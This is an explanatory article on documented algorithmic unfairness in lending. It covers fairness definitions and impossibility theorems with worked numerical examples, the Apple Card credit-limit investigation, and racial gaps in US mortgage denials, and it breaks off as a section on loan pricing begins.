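# Documented cases of algorithmic unfairness in lending, online platforms and medical diagnosis

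## What makes an automated decision unfair to a group, and how a case is checked

Algorithmic unfairness, or algorithmic bias, occurs when an automated system treats one group of people worse than another without a good enough reason. Lenders use automated systems to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Online platforms use them to choose which pictures, posts and adverts each person sees, and hospitals use them to choose patients for tests or extra care. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination.

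Reports of unfairness are hard to judge because a gap between two groups may come from the system, the data behind it, the people who act on its output, or differences that existed before the system was built. People also mean different things by "fair". In the best-known dispute, over a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, both sides had correct figures but used different definitions of fairness.

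*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, separates allocational harm, the inequitable distribution of things like loans and jobs, from representational harm, the portrayal of people in text or pictures in a demeaning or stereotyped way because of who they are. A refused mortgage and a missed diagnosis are both allocational harms. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men doesn't deprive any particular woman of anything, but *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) explains that such output can affect what people believe about a group, and so its standing in society. The difference affects how a case is checked, because an analyst can compare a lending decision with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, but a portrayal has no later outcome of that kind. People therefore have to argue about which standard to apply as well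 as about the measurement.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* traces disparate impact to a Supreme Court decision interpreting a statute. The most important statutes it covers for lending are the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which applies to the sale, advertising and financing of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Whether disparate impact still counts under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is disputed. The federal regulator dropped it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s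 Final Rule* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations have sued.

### How a score becomes a decision

To predict who will repay a loan, a lender's developers start with data on past borrowers. For each borrower, they have inputs, such as income, existing debts and payment history, and a label, which is the outcome the system learns to predict. In this case, the label is whether the person defaulted. The finished model turns a new applicant's inputs into a score, a number that represents the chance of repayment. The lender then picks a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from refusal to approval. Two lenders can use the same score and still have different gaps between groups because they chose different cut-offs.

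Much of this unfairness depends on proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something else. Developers rarely have data on the outcome they care about, so they use a related one that has been recorded. Courts, for example, want to predict future crime but have records of arrests. An input can also be a proxy for a trait that nobody meant to use. A postcode carries information about race, and many weak clues together can reveal a person's sex almost as well as a question on the form. Removing that question therefore often changes little, and a company does not answer the complaint by saying that its system never sees the applicant's sex.

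### One lender and two groups

Suppose the lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants would repay and 20 would default. In group B, 60 would repay and 40 would default. The shares who would repay, 80% and 60%, are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the system approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so its error rates are the same for both.

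Group A has 76 approved applicants, of whom 72 repay and 4 default, a repayment rate of 94.7%. Group B has 62 approved applicants, of whom 54 repay and 8 default, a repayment rate of 87.1%.

An applicant who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group, which is one sensible idea of fairness. But group B gets 14 fewer loans per hundred applicants, and loans to group B are more likely to go bad. The same system, with the same error rates, might therefore seem to favour group A to someone who saw only the approvals, and group B to someone who saw only the repayment figures.

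The lender could try to even out the approvals. It would need 14 more loans in group B, and only 6 of the 38 people it refused there would have repaid. Even if it somehow found all 6, the other 8 loans would go to defaulters, and repayment in group B would fall to 78.9%. Evening out repayment pulls the other way. If the lender keeps the 54 repayers, it can afford only 3 defaulters alongside them, which leaves 57 approvals. (That is generous to the lender, since it assumes a system that can turn away 5 more defaulters without losing a single repayer. A higher cut-off would normally cost some of both.)

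| | Approved, of 100 | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Repayment among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 76 | 90% | 20% | 94.7% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 62 | 90% | 20% | 87.1% |
| Group B, equal approvals, best case | 76 | 100% | 40% | 78.9% |
| Group B, equal repayment | 57 | 90% | 7.5% | 94.7% |

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as now a general convention in fairness research. With equal error rates, group B's approval rate is 82% of group A's, so the lender passes. With equal repayment rates, it is 75%, so the lender fails, even though an approval is then equally reliable in both groups.

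### Why the measures conflict

The numbers in the example are not specially chosen to cause trouble. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an equation that ties the measures together. Write $p$ for a group's base rate and $v$ for the share of approved applicants who repay, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. Among the approved, defaulters stand to repayers as $1-v$ to $v$. Counting the same people as fractions of all defaulters and all repayers, and rearranging, gives

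$$\text{share of defaulters approved} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times\text{share of repayers approved}$$

For group A this is 4 × 1/18 × 0.9, which is 20%. With group B's base rate and the other values unchanged, it is 1.5 × 1/18 × 0.9, which is the 7.5% in the last row of the table. So if approvals are equally reliable in both groups and repayers have the same chance of approval in both, defaulters can have the same chance of approval only if the base rates are equal.

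Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, the score at the centre of the reoffending dispute. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS classed black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found that both statements were true. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, if the score is equally reliable for both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, the equation gives a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

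The equation takes the base rates as given, but they are also measurements. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% is an error in the label, and it can't be detected by analyzing the error rates.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a matching result for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. In their strict version, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% go on to have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have the outcome do too. All three conditions can hold together only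 if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $y$ the average for people without it, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Then $px + (1-p)y = p$. Two groups with different values of $p$ can both satisfy this equation only if $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that the argument applies equally to human decision-makers, so returning decisions to loan officers would not remove the conflict. They also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

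*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with the general statement that, when base rates differ between groups, no two of equal approval rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, using a score calibrated by construction, and error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off. Setting a separate cut-off for each group can make the error rates equal, but then two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group, which looks a lot like disparate treatment.

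There are ways around the theorem under some conditions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites a proof by Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) that decisions based on a calibrated score can sometimes have equal error rates across groups. It adds its own construction, in which people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Both require a designer who is free to shape the system for this purpose. Most disputes concern a system already in use, for which *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) may be more useful. It treats unfairness as a matter of degree. For a model calibrated over the whole population, the weighted violations of Kleinberg's conditions add up to a definite total, which the paper calls an "unfairness budget".

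The theorem implies that some measure will show a gap when base rates differ, but this does not excuse every gap a company has. A lender that relies on the theorem still has to show that base rates differ by enough to account for the gap people are complaining about.

### Questions to put to a case

1. Which people does the claim compare? A raw comparison takes everyone. A like-for-like comparison matches people, or adjusts the figures, for stated characteristics such as credit history. Adjustment can remove a false alarm, and it can also hide the problem. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another textbook chapter, gives the example of a company that says its pay gap between men and women disappears after an adjustment for performance reviews. Perhaps it does, but then someone should ask why the reviews differ.

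2. Is the gap real? With only 100 applicants in each group, the 14-point gap in approvals has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 27 points. The gap in repayment, just under 8 points, has an interval from about minus 2 to plus 17, so it could easily be chance. A report that gives percentages without the number of people behind them has left out something essential.

3. Which measure fits the use? For a screening test that leads to a second look, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests comparing the missed-case rate, which is the share of people with a condition whom the system declares free of it. For detention it suggests the rate of false alarms, because each one is a person held who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a physician reads against a single cut-off it suggests calibration. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions,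 and finds them hard to justify for predicting reoffending. In lending the choice is more open: a creditworthy applicant cares about the share of repayers who get loans, and a lender about what a given score means.

4. Where does the gap enter? It may lie in an input that acts as a proxy for race, in a label that records the wrong thing, in training data with too few people from one group, or in the cut-off. It may also lie with the people who use the system, or outside it altogether. The answer decides who can fix it. New training data will do nothing about a badly chosen label.

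5. Did the repair close the gap? The test should use data other than those that the repair itself adjusted. Sariola and colleagues (2026), whose work *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* summarises, found that resampling hiring data to even out the base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures. Data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. It also helps to ask whether the company looked for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap.

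### How much each kind of evidence can show

A complaint is usually the first and weakest evidence that an automated decision was unfair. When husbands and wives compared their Apple Card credit limits in 2019, the differences gave them a reason to investigate, but they couldn't tell what caused the differences or how common they were among other couples.

An outside audit tests a system through its inputs and outputs, without access to its code or data. The most precise method is the paired test, in which the auditor gives the system two inputs that differ only in sex or race and compares the outputs. The method comes from studies of human decisions. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which Edelman, Luca and Svirsky wrote to the hosts of 6,400 Airbnb listings from invented guest accounts that were identical except for names signalling race and sex. Hosts accepted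 50% of enquiries under white-sounding names and 42% under African-American-sounding ones. The gap was much smaller among hosts who already had a review from a black guest, which would be hard to explain if the result were a quirk of the experiment's design.

Such audits can show that a system, or the people using it, responds to a trait. They are less good at measuring the resulting harm. A name chosen to signal race may also signal class. The auditor's invented cases may not resemble the real applicants, and *P2NIA* (2025) shows that an auditor who lacks the platform's own mix of people gets a biased estimate. Outside tests also tend not to identify the cause. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists among their known limits that the auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately or suggest remedies.

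The system's own data is the strongest evidence, because it covers the real applicants and the real decisions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, would also give auditors documentation and the developer's internal test results, so they can examine how the system was developed. But the quality of access matters a great deal, and the company usually sets the terms. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They gave the auditor summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Common privacy measures, such as trimming or anonymising the individual records, could greatly increase the auditor's errors, even though the task was only to compare rates between groups. Zaccour and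 colleagues think limited access also caused much of the methodological dispute over COMPAS.

Even a lender with complete files can't tell whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the example, 8 of the 24 people refused in group A and 6 of the 38 refused in group B would have repaid, but a real lender could not know those figures. To measure its error rates properly, it would have to approve some applicants regardless of their scores and wait to see whether they repaid. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes this experiment as ethically fraught and rarely done. Hospitals have the same problem with patients who are never tested.

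## Checking a complaint about unequal credit limits: the Apple Card

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. People applied on an iPhone and, if approved, could start spending within minutes. Three months after the launch, customers accused the bank of giving women lower limits than men, and a regulator investigated. The regulator had access to the bank's own files, which are the strongest kind of evidence, but the public has seen very little of them.

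### The complaints

On 7 November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, began tweeting that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. He said that they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state (where the law treats most of what a couple acquires as belonging to both), and that she had the higher credit score (Telford, 2019, *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs*). Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, though they had no separate accounts or assets. Dozens of other customers told similar stories. On 9 November the head of New York's financial regulator announced an investigation.

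Two days later, Hansson's wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, published her own account, *About the Apple Card* (2019). She wrote that she had held credit in the United States for far longer than her husband and had never made a late payment. Staff told her "It's just the algorithm." A manager who knew about the tweets then said the bank would raise her limit to match his, but gave no real explanation. Within days the bank had done the same for Wozniak's wife.

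Those increases are poor evidence for either side. The bank may have reviewed the two files and found that it had been too cautious, or it may have wanted two well-known families to stop complaining. The tweets were also one-sided, since wives with higher limits than their husbands had little reason to join in. For example, *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019) reports that Wieczner, a journalist, had a limit of $20,000 while her husband got $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical.

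In a statement quoted by Wieczner and Morris, Carey Halio, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs Bank, wrote that the bank did not know an applicant's sex or marital status. She attributed many of the surprisingly low limits to applicants having little credit history of their own, because their existing cards were supplemental cards on a spouse's account.

### What the regulator checked

The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. Investigators read several thousand pages of records from the bank and Apple, and interviewed applicants who had complained. They found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank had intentionally judged women by a different standard.

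They also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department about discrimination. In every case the bank cited factors such as credit score, income, existing debt or missed payments. The department considered all of these lawful, and the decisions seemed to follow the bank's own policy.

In the third check, the department's analysts ran a regression on data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. A regression fits an equation that predicts an outcome from several characteristics at once, so analysts can see whether sex still makes a difference among people who are alike in the others. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the bank had not broken fair lending law through disparate treatment or disparate impact.

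An invented example shows what this kind of check can do. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $10,000 to everyone with a long credit history and $2,000 to everyone with a short one. Among its applicants, 70% of men and 40% of women have long histories. The average limit is then $7,600 for men (0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 2,000) and $5,200 for women (0.4 × 10,000 + 0.6 × 2,000). Anyone who compares the averages will find women $2,400 behind. Now an analyst fits the equation

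$$\text{limit} = a + b\times\text{woman} + c\times\text{long history}$$

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "long history" is 1 or 0 in the same way. The data fit perfectly with $a$ = 2,000, $c$ = 8,000 and $b$ = 0. Like for like, the gap has vanished. If the bank had also knocked $500 off every woman's limit, $b$ would have come out at −500, however different the two groups' credit histories were.

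### What the regression could miss

In the example, $b$ had to be zero because the bank's rule uses only credit history, so two people with the same history always get the same limit. The same is true of any automated model that does not take sex as an input. If an analyst holds all the model's inputs equal, any remaining difference between men's and women's limits must come from flaws in the analyst's equation or from decisions that staff changed by hand.

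A regression of this kind is therefore a reasonable test for disparate treatment but a bad one for disparate impact, because it assumes every input is justified. Halio's point about not knowing an applicant's sex can't settle the matter either, because the invented bank doesn't know it and still gives its female customers $2,400 less credit on average.

To test for disparate impact, an analyst would start from the raw gap and find which inputs produce it. The analyst would then check whether each of those inputs predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect, and whether the bank could have used something else. The department may have done this, but its report does not include the model, the list of characteristics held equal, the coefficients or the size of any gap before adjustment. It is also unclear whether "outcomes" covers approvals, limits, interest rates or all of them.

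The department also doesn't explain how its analysts knew which applicants were women, given that the bank said it didn't know. Analysts often guess sex from first names, and wrong guesses mix the groups together and make a gap look smaller. In the invented example, with equal numbers of men and women, putting one person in twenty in the wrong group would shrink the raw gap from $2,400 to $2,160. That error is small, but readers of the department's report can't tell how large the real one was.

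### How the choice of controls changes the answer

The characteristics that an analyst holds equal are called controls, and they can change the result a great deal. The best illustration is a study of credit cards in general by two Federal Reserve economists, Blascak and Tranfaglia (2021, revised 2026). *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* links mortgage records, which include the borrower's sex, to credit-bureau files, which include the credit scores that many mortgage studies lack. Its main comparison is of about 530,000 people's total credit limits across all cards, two years after they took out a mortgage without a co-borrower.

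| Characteristics held equal | Women's average total limit, compared with men's |
|---|---|
| None | About $1,500 lower |
| Full set, including income, credit score and number of cards | $1,312 lower |
| Full set except income | $3,218 lower |
| Full set except number of cards | $317 higher |

Men in the sample earned more, and lenders give higher limits to people with higher incomes, so the gap in limits between men and women grows when the analyst ignores income. The effect of the number of cards is harder to interpret. Women held slightly more cards than men, 3.38 against 3.22 on average, with less credit on each. Women therefore had lower limits than men with the same number of cards.

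The estimated difference between men's and women's credit limits changes sign depending on whether the analysis controls for the number of cards a person has. Blascak and Tranfaglia include this control because the limit on a person's next card depends on how many cards they already have. They also acknowledge that the number of cards and the total limit affect each other. For example, a woman may get a second card because the limit on her first is low. The control then compares her with men who have two cards, even though her second card is a result of her low limit. A researcher might leave out the control to measure how much women can borrow in total, or keep it to measure how lenders treat similar customers.

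Men's average credit limit was higher than women's because of people with very high limits. At the median and below, women's limits were about $100 to $300 higher than men's.

Blascak and Tranfaglia think differential treatment is unlikely to explain the gap, since lenders have largely automated their decisions. Automation is a good reason to doubt that prejudiced loan officers caused the gap, but it doesn't rule out inputs that put women at a disadvantage. The study is also weak evidence about the couples who complained about the Apple Card. It excludes joint mortgages, because the data did not show which borrower was which, and a total built up over many years differs from the first limit on a new card.

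### When the account is in the husband's name

Credit history is the most important control when comparing married couples. The department found that, among couples who complained, the two spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a long and varied record of repayment as a sign that someone will repay in future, so they may offer the spouses quite different limits.

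But a credit file records whose name is on an account, and that person isn't always the one who paid. If a couple pays a mortgage from shared money for ten years but only the husband signed for it, the payments appear only in his file. Lenders helped create such arrangements. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, they typically expected a woman to have a man co-sign, even if she had a job. A lender that relies on credit history can carry some of that inequality into today's decisions without anyone at the bank intending it.

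Suppose that, in the invented example, half the women with short histories (30 in every 100 women) have spent years helping to pay off a mortgage or card in their husband's name. If the bank counted those accounts, 70% of women would have long histories, the same as men, and their average limit would be $7,600. The whole gap would therefore come from how the accounts were recorded, even though the regression gives $b$ = 0 with the original records.

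Whether it is fair to hold credit history equal depends a lot on whether the same history indicates the same risk for women and men. If women with thin files repay more reliably than men with equally thin files, the bank's score is miscalibrated and underrates those women. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Telford that women tend to be better credit risks than men after accounting for income and other factors. If that was true of Apple Card applicants with similar files, it would support the complaint. Outsiders can't check because the department published no repayment figures for men and women.

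US law already addresses part of this problem. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that uses credit history must consider accounts that both spouses may use or are both liable for. If the applicant asks, the lender must also consider accounts in her spouse's name alone that she can show accurately reflect her own creditworthiness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes the text as *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. A companion rule, reproduced on the compliance website BankersOnline, requires lenders that report to credit bureaus to mark new accounts to reflect both spouses' participation.

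These rules might have helped some of the people who complained, but the second rule in § 1002.6 helps only applicants who know to ask. Few people applying on a phone for a decision within minutes are likely to ask a bank to consider their husband's mortgage. The department's report does not cover whether anyone did, or how the bank responded.

The card's design made matters worse by requiring each spouse to apply alone and receive a separate limit. Couples often share a card by making one of them an authorised user, who can spend on the account without a credit check and usually without legal responsibility for the debt. The Apple Card did not allow this at launch, and still did not in March 2021, although the companies were reportedly planning a shared version. Allowing it would have spared many couples the surprise of unequal limits, but would not have solved the underlying problem. As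 the department points out, lenders may give less weight to an account on which someone is only an authorised user, so a wife who relies on her husband's card can end up with a weaker credit file.

### Two readings of the result

Goldman Sachs welcomed the department's conclusion, and its position on intent is strong. The law allows a bank to offer different terms to people whose creditworthiness differs, and it does not entitle spouses to equal limits just because they share a bank account. The bank also explained each decision when the department asked, which casts doubt on the claim that nobody could know why the model gave a particular limit.

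Hansson, one of the critics, told Bloomberg in 2019 that he saw no intent to discriminate but that there was "a gender-discrimination outcome," according to Banking Dive, a trade publication. The department partly agreed with the wider point. It wrote that credit scores can reflect and perpetuate inequality even when lenders use them lawfully, and that the laws on lending discrimination need strengthening. The critics and the department disagree mainly about whether a lender is responsible for inequality already present in the data it uses.

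The published evidence makes it fairly likely that the bank treated women and men with the same credit file alike. It gives much less information about how women's limits compared with men's overall. In the original complaint, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson said she had the longer US credit history and the higher score, the opposite of what the thin-file explanation would predict. The department published no individual files, so the public still doesn't know the reason for her first limit.

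### Did the repairs work?

The department did find fault with the bank's customer service. Federal law required the bank to give reasons only when it refused credit, so a customer with an unexpectedly low limit had no right to an explanation. New customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal. The department thought the bank had been unprepared for surprising results and that pressure to launch by a set date had made this worse.

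The bank dropped the waiting period in November 2019, and the Apple Card website now describes the information the bank uses in its decisions. In June 2020 the companies started Path to Apple Card, which gives rejected applicants a list of steps towards approval, such as paying down debt. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and the bank had approved nearly 5,000 of them. These changes probably made the process less frustrating, but they did not alter how the bank set limits for women with little credit history. The department gave no figures for men and women before and after the changes.

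An earlier experiment came closer to the cause. For some months after the launch, the bank offered certain applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let it see their record of buying Apple devices. It gave those it approved a limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the extra data did not make its predictions more accurate. The experiment was aimed at people with little credit history in general. Counting the accounts that a wife had helped to pay would have been a more direct test, but there is no sign in the department's report that the bank tried it.

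The CFPB would now treat a similar complaint differently, because its rule dropping disparate impact took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). A neutral factor such as credit history is now a problem under Regulation B only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. But on 22 April, the day the CFPB published the rule, New York's regulator sent the state's lenders a letter reminding them that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful under New York law, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies’ fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026). A wife in New York could therefore still ask the state to examine how a bank's use of credit history affects women, even if nobody at the bank meant to disadvantage them.

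## Comparing mortgage denials and prices by race

American mortgage lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants in 2018 and 2019, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024). People who object to such a gap may be claiming that lenders treat Black applicants worse than white applicants with the same finances, that credit scores are less accurate for Black applicants, or that past inequality has left Black applicants with weaker finances on paper. All three can be true at once, but each requires different evidence and a different remedy. Much of the argument about mortgages arises because people test one claim and treat the result as settling another.

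Mortgages are easier to study than credit cards because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders to report every application to the government, including the applicant's race. The public version of these records leaves out some details, and the measured racial gaps in denials and prices depend heavily on whether an analyst has them.

### What the public records show

The best-known analysis of the public records comes from The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, Martinez (2021) started with more than 17 million applications from 2019. He kept the 2.43 million in which a lender had made or refused a conventional loan (one without government insurance) to buy a home the applicant would live in.

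Martinez used logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes. His model had 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, property value and the type of lender. It also included the share of an applicant's income that goes on debts and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Lenders had criticised earlier analyses for leaving out these two variables, which the government had only recently made public. Martinez reported that, with the other variables held equal, Black applicants were 1.8 times as likely as white applicants to be refused. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

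These figures are ratios of odds, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. If a lender refuses 8% of white applicants, the odds of refusal are 8 to 92. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a refusal rate of 13.5%, which is 69% higher than 8%, not 80%. The difference is modest here but can be much larger. Martinez also reports that applicants who spend at least half their income on debts were 45.6 times as likely to be refused as those with healthy finances. If lenders refused 5% of applicants with healthy finances, 45.6 times that rate would be 228%, which is impossible.

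A ratio can also make a small gap sound large. In *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimated that the denial rate was 2.9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, after adjustment. Lenders denied 3.0% of the white applicants in the sample. It would therefore be accurate to say either that lenders were nearly twice as likely to deny Black applicants or that they denied about three more in every hundred.

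The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), the lenders' trade body, objected that Martinez had left out credit scores and credit history, which the public records do not contain. This was a serious omission, since Martinez himself cites figures showing that white applicants' median score was 35 points higher than Black applicants' for the standard type of conventional loan. But he also notes that the CFPB, which has the scores, found that lenders refused people of colour more often even with scores held equal. Adding the scores would therefore probably shrink the gap but not remove it.

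The Markup also lacked the recommendations of the software that most lenders use to assess applications, as its editor acknowledged in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021). The main article's headline referred to bias hidden in "mortgage-approval algorithms", but the data covered only lenders' final decisions, so Martinez could not tell whether the software or the staff had produced the gap.

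### What credit scores and software recommendations add

Bhutta and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, had both missing pieces. They used the confidential version of the records for nearly 9 million applications, including refinancing and government-insured loans. Each application had gone through one of three automated underwriting systems, which estimate the risk of default and recommend whether to approve the loan. These systems may not use race or an obvious proxy for it, such as a postcode. An underwriter on the lender's staff makes the final decision.

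| Characteristics held equal | Black applicants' extra refusals, in percentage points | Hispanic applicants' | Asian applicants' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debts, income, loan, location and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The full set of controls accounts for more than three-quarters of the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants. If 8% of white applicants are refused, the remaining gap of 2 percentage points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3, compared with The Markup's 1.8. The samples differ, so credit scores may not explain the whole difference between the two ratios. But a study of conventional loans at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, also found a remaining gap of only 2 to 3 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, according to National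 Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*.

Human discretion cannot explain most of the original gap. The software recommended against Black applicants 8.5 percentage points more often than against white applicants, so a lender that always followed it would have had nearly the same gap. Lenders departed from the recommendation for 15% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. Some of these departures came from stricter rules that a lender applied to everyone, such as a higher minimum credit score. But even after accounting for recorded finances, lenders were more likely to reject minority applicants whom the software had recommended approving, and to approve white applicants whom it had recommended against.

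### How much of the last two points is discrimination

Bhutta and colleagues think that 2 points overstates the role of disparate treatment, because the records still omit things that lenders can see, such as an applicant's cash reserves. They tested this using the software's recommendations. Among applicants with the same recorded finances, the software recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often. The software was not given applicants' race, so it must have been responding to something missing from the records.

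Bhutta and colleagues also rated each of the 100 largest lenders on strictness, meaning how often it refused white applicants with comparable finances. The unexplained gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants was 3.8 percentage points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the most lenient third. Strict lenders also had fewer late payments. The researchers infer that these lenders have tougher rules on factors missing from the records, and that minority applicants more often fail to meet them.

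The software test is more convincing than the comparison of lenders. A lender that denies more applicants has more opportunities to discriminate, so its gap in percentage points would tend to be larger even if its bias were proportionally no worse. Strict rules may also have a disparate impact. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not be entirely justified when the government bears most of the risk of default.

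For Black applicants, the remaining gap was 1.9 points larger at online lenders, where applicants have little or no personal contact with staff. Face-to-face prejudice should produce a smaller gap there, so the result counts against that explanation, but it does not rule out a problem in the online lenders' own rules or software.

Some of the controls may also hide unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed their extra refusals of minority applicants to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Black borrowers who got a mortgage were more likely than similar white borrowers to report having to redo paperwork because of delays. If loan officers give Black applicants less help, the resulting refusals will look justified in the file. Bhutta and colleagues mention a study by Frame and others that fits this explanation, in which minority applicants were more likely to complete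 an application and get a loan when they had a minority loan officer.

Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu attribute much more of the gap to discrimination. They used the timing of loans within each month to estimate that disparate treatment caused at least half of a 7-point gap, measured without controls for credit score. An applicant's creditworthiness should not depend on the date, so a gap that changes over the month suggests that lenders' behaviour is changing. But their result, at least 3.5 points, is difficult to reconcile with a remaining gap of 2 points that is itself partly due to missing information.

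Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) kept their range of 1 to 2 points for minority groups when they published their paper in the *Journal of Finance*. A comparable study of lending in Boston in the early 1990s found about 8 points. Discrimination in approvals has probably fallen a great deal since then, though the recent evidence does not show that it has ended.

### Judging a single lender: Navy Federal

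A small average gap nationwide can hide a serious problem at one lender. The Markup's *Dozens of Mortgage Lenders Showed Significant Disparities. Here Are the Worst* (2021) named seven lenders with especially wide gaps. One was Navy Federal Credit Union, which serves members of the armed forces and their families. Using 1,467 applications from Black people, Martinez estimated that its odds of denying a Black applicant were 2.1 times its odds of denying a similar white applicant. The credit union replied that the findings did not accurately reflect its lending. CNN reported on its racial gap in 2023, and lawsuits followed.

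The Markup's figure, like its national one, lacks credit scores, and it has other problems. Martinez tested 72 lenders and got significant, usable results for 26. Chance usually makes some of the worst performers picked from a long list look worse than they are. The mix of applicants also differs from lender to lender. Lennar Mortgage, another of the seven, said it received more applications from Black and Latino people than other lenders did, and approved them at a higher rate than the national average. A lender that encourages people with borderline finances to apply may have to refuse more of them.

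The Markup excluded mortgages that the Department of Veterans Affairs guarantees. This may matter particularly for Navy Federal, because many military families are eligible for these mortgages. If Black members tend to use them, applications for conventional mortgages will not accurately reflect how the credit union treats Black members overall.

But Bhutta and colleagues, whose data did include credit scores, also found large differences between lenders. At least 85 of the 100 largest had an unexplained gap between Black and white applicants, and at least ten had a gap of 4 points or more. The low national average is therefore weak evidence about whether Navy Federal treated Black applicants unfairly, as is The Markup's figure. The strongest evidence would be Navy Federal's records of applicants' credit scores, its software's recommendations and its reasons for refusal, which plaintiffs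 in a lawsuit can ask a court to make it disclose.

### Prices on guaranteed loans

Lenders can also treat borrowers unequally by charging them different interest rates. They can usually defend a higher rate by arguing that the borrower is more likely to default. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found a way to rule out much of that defence.

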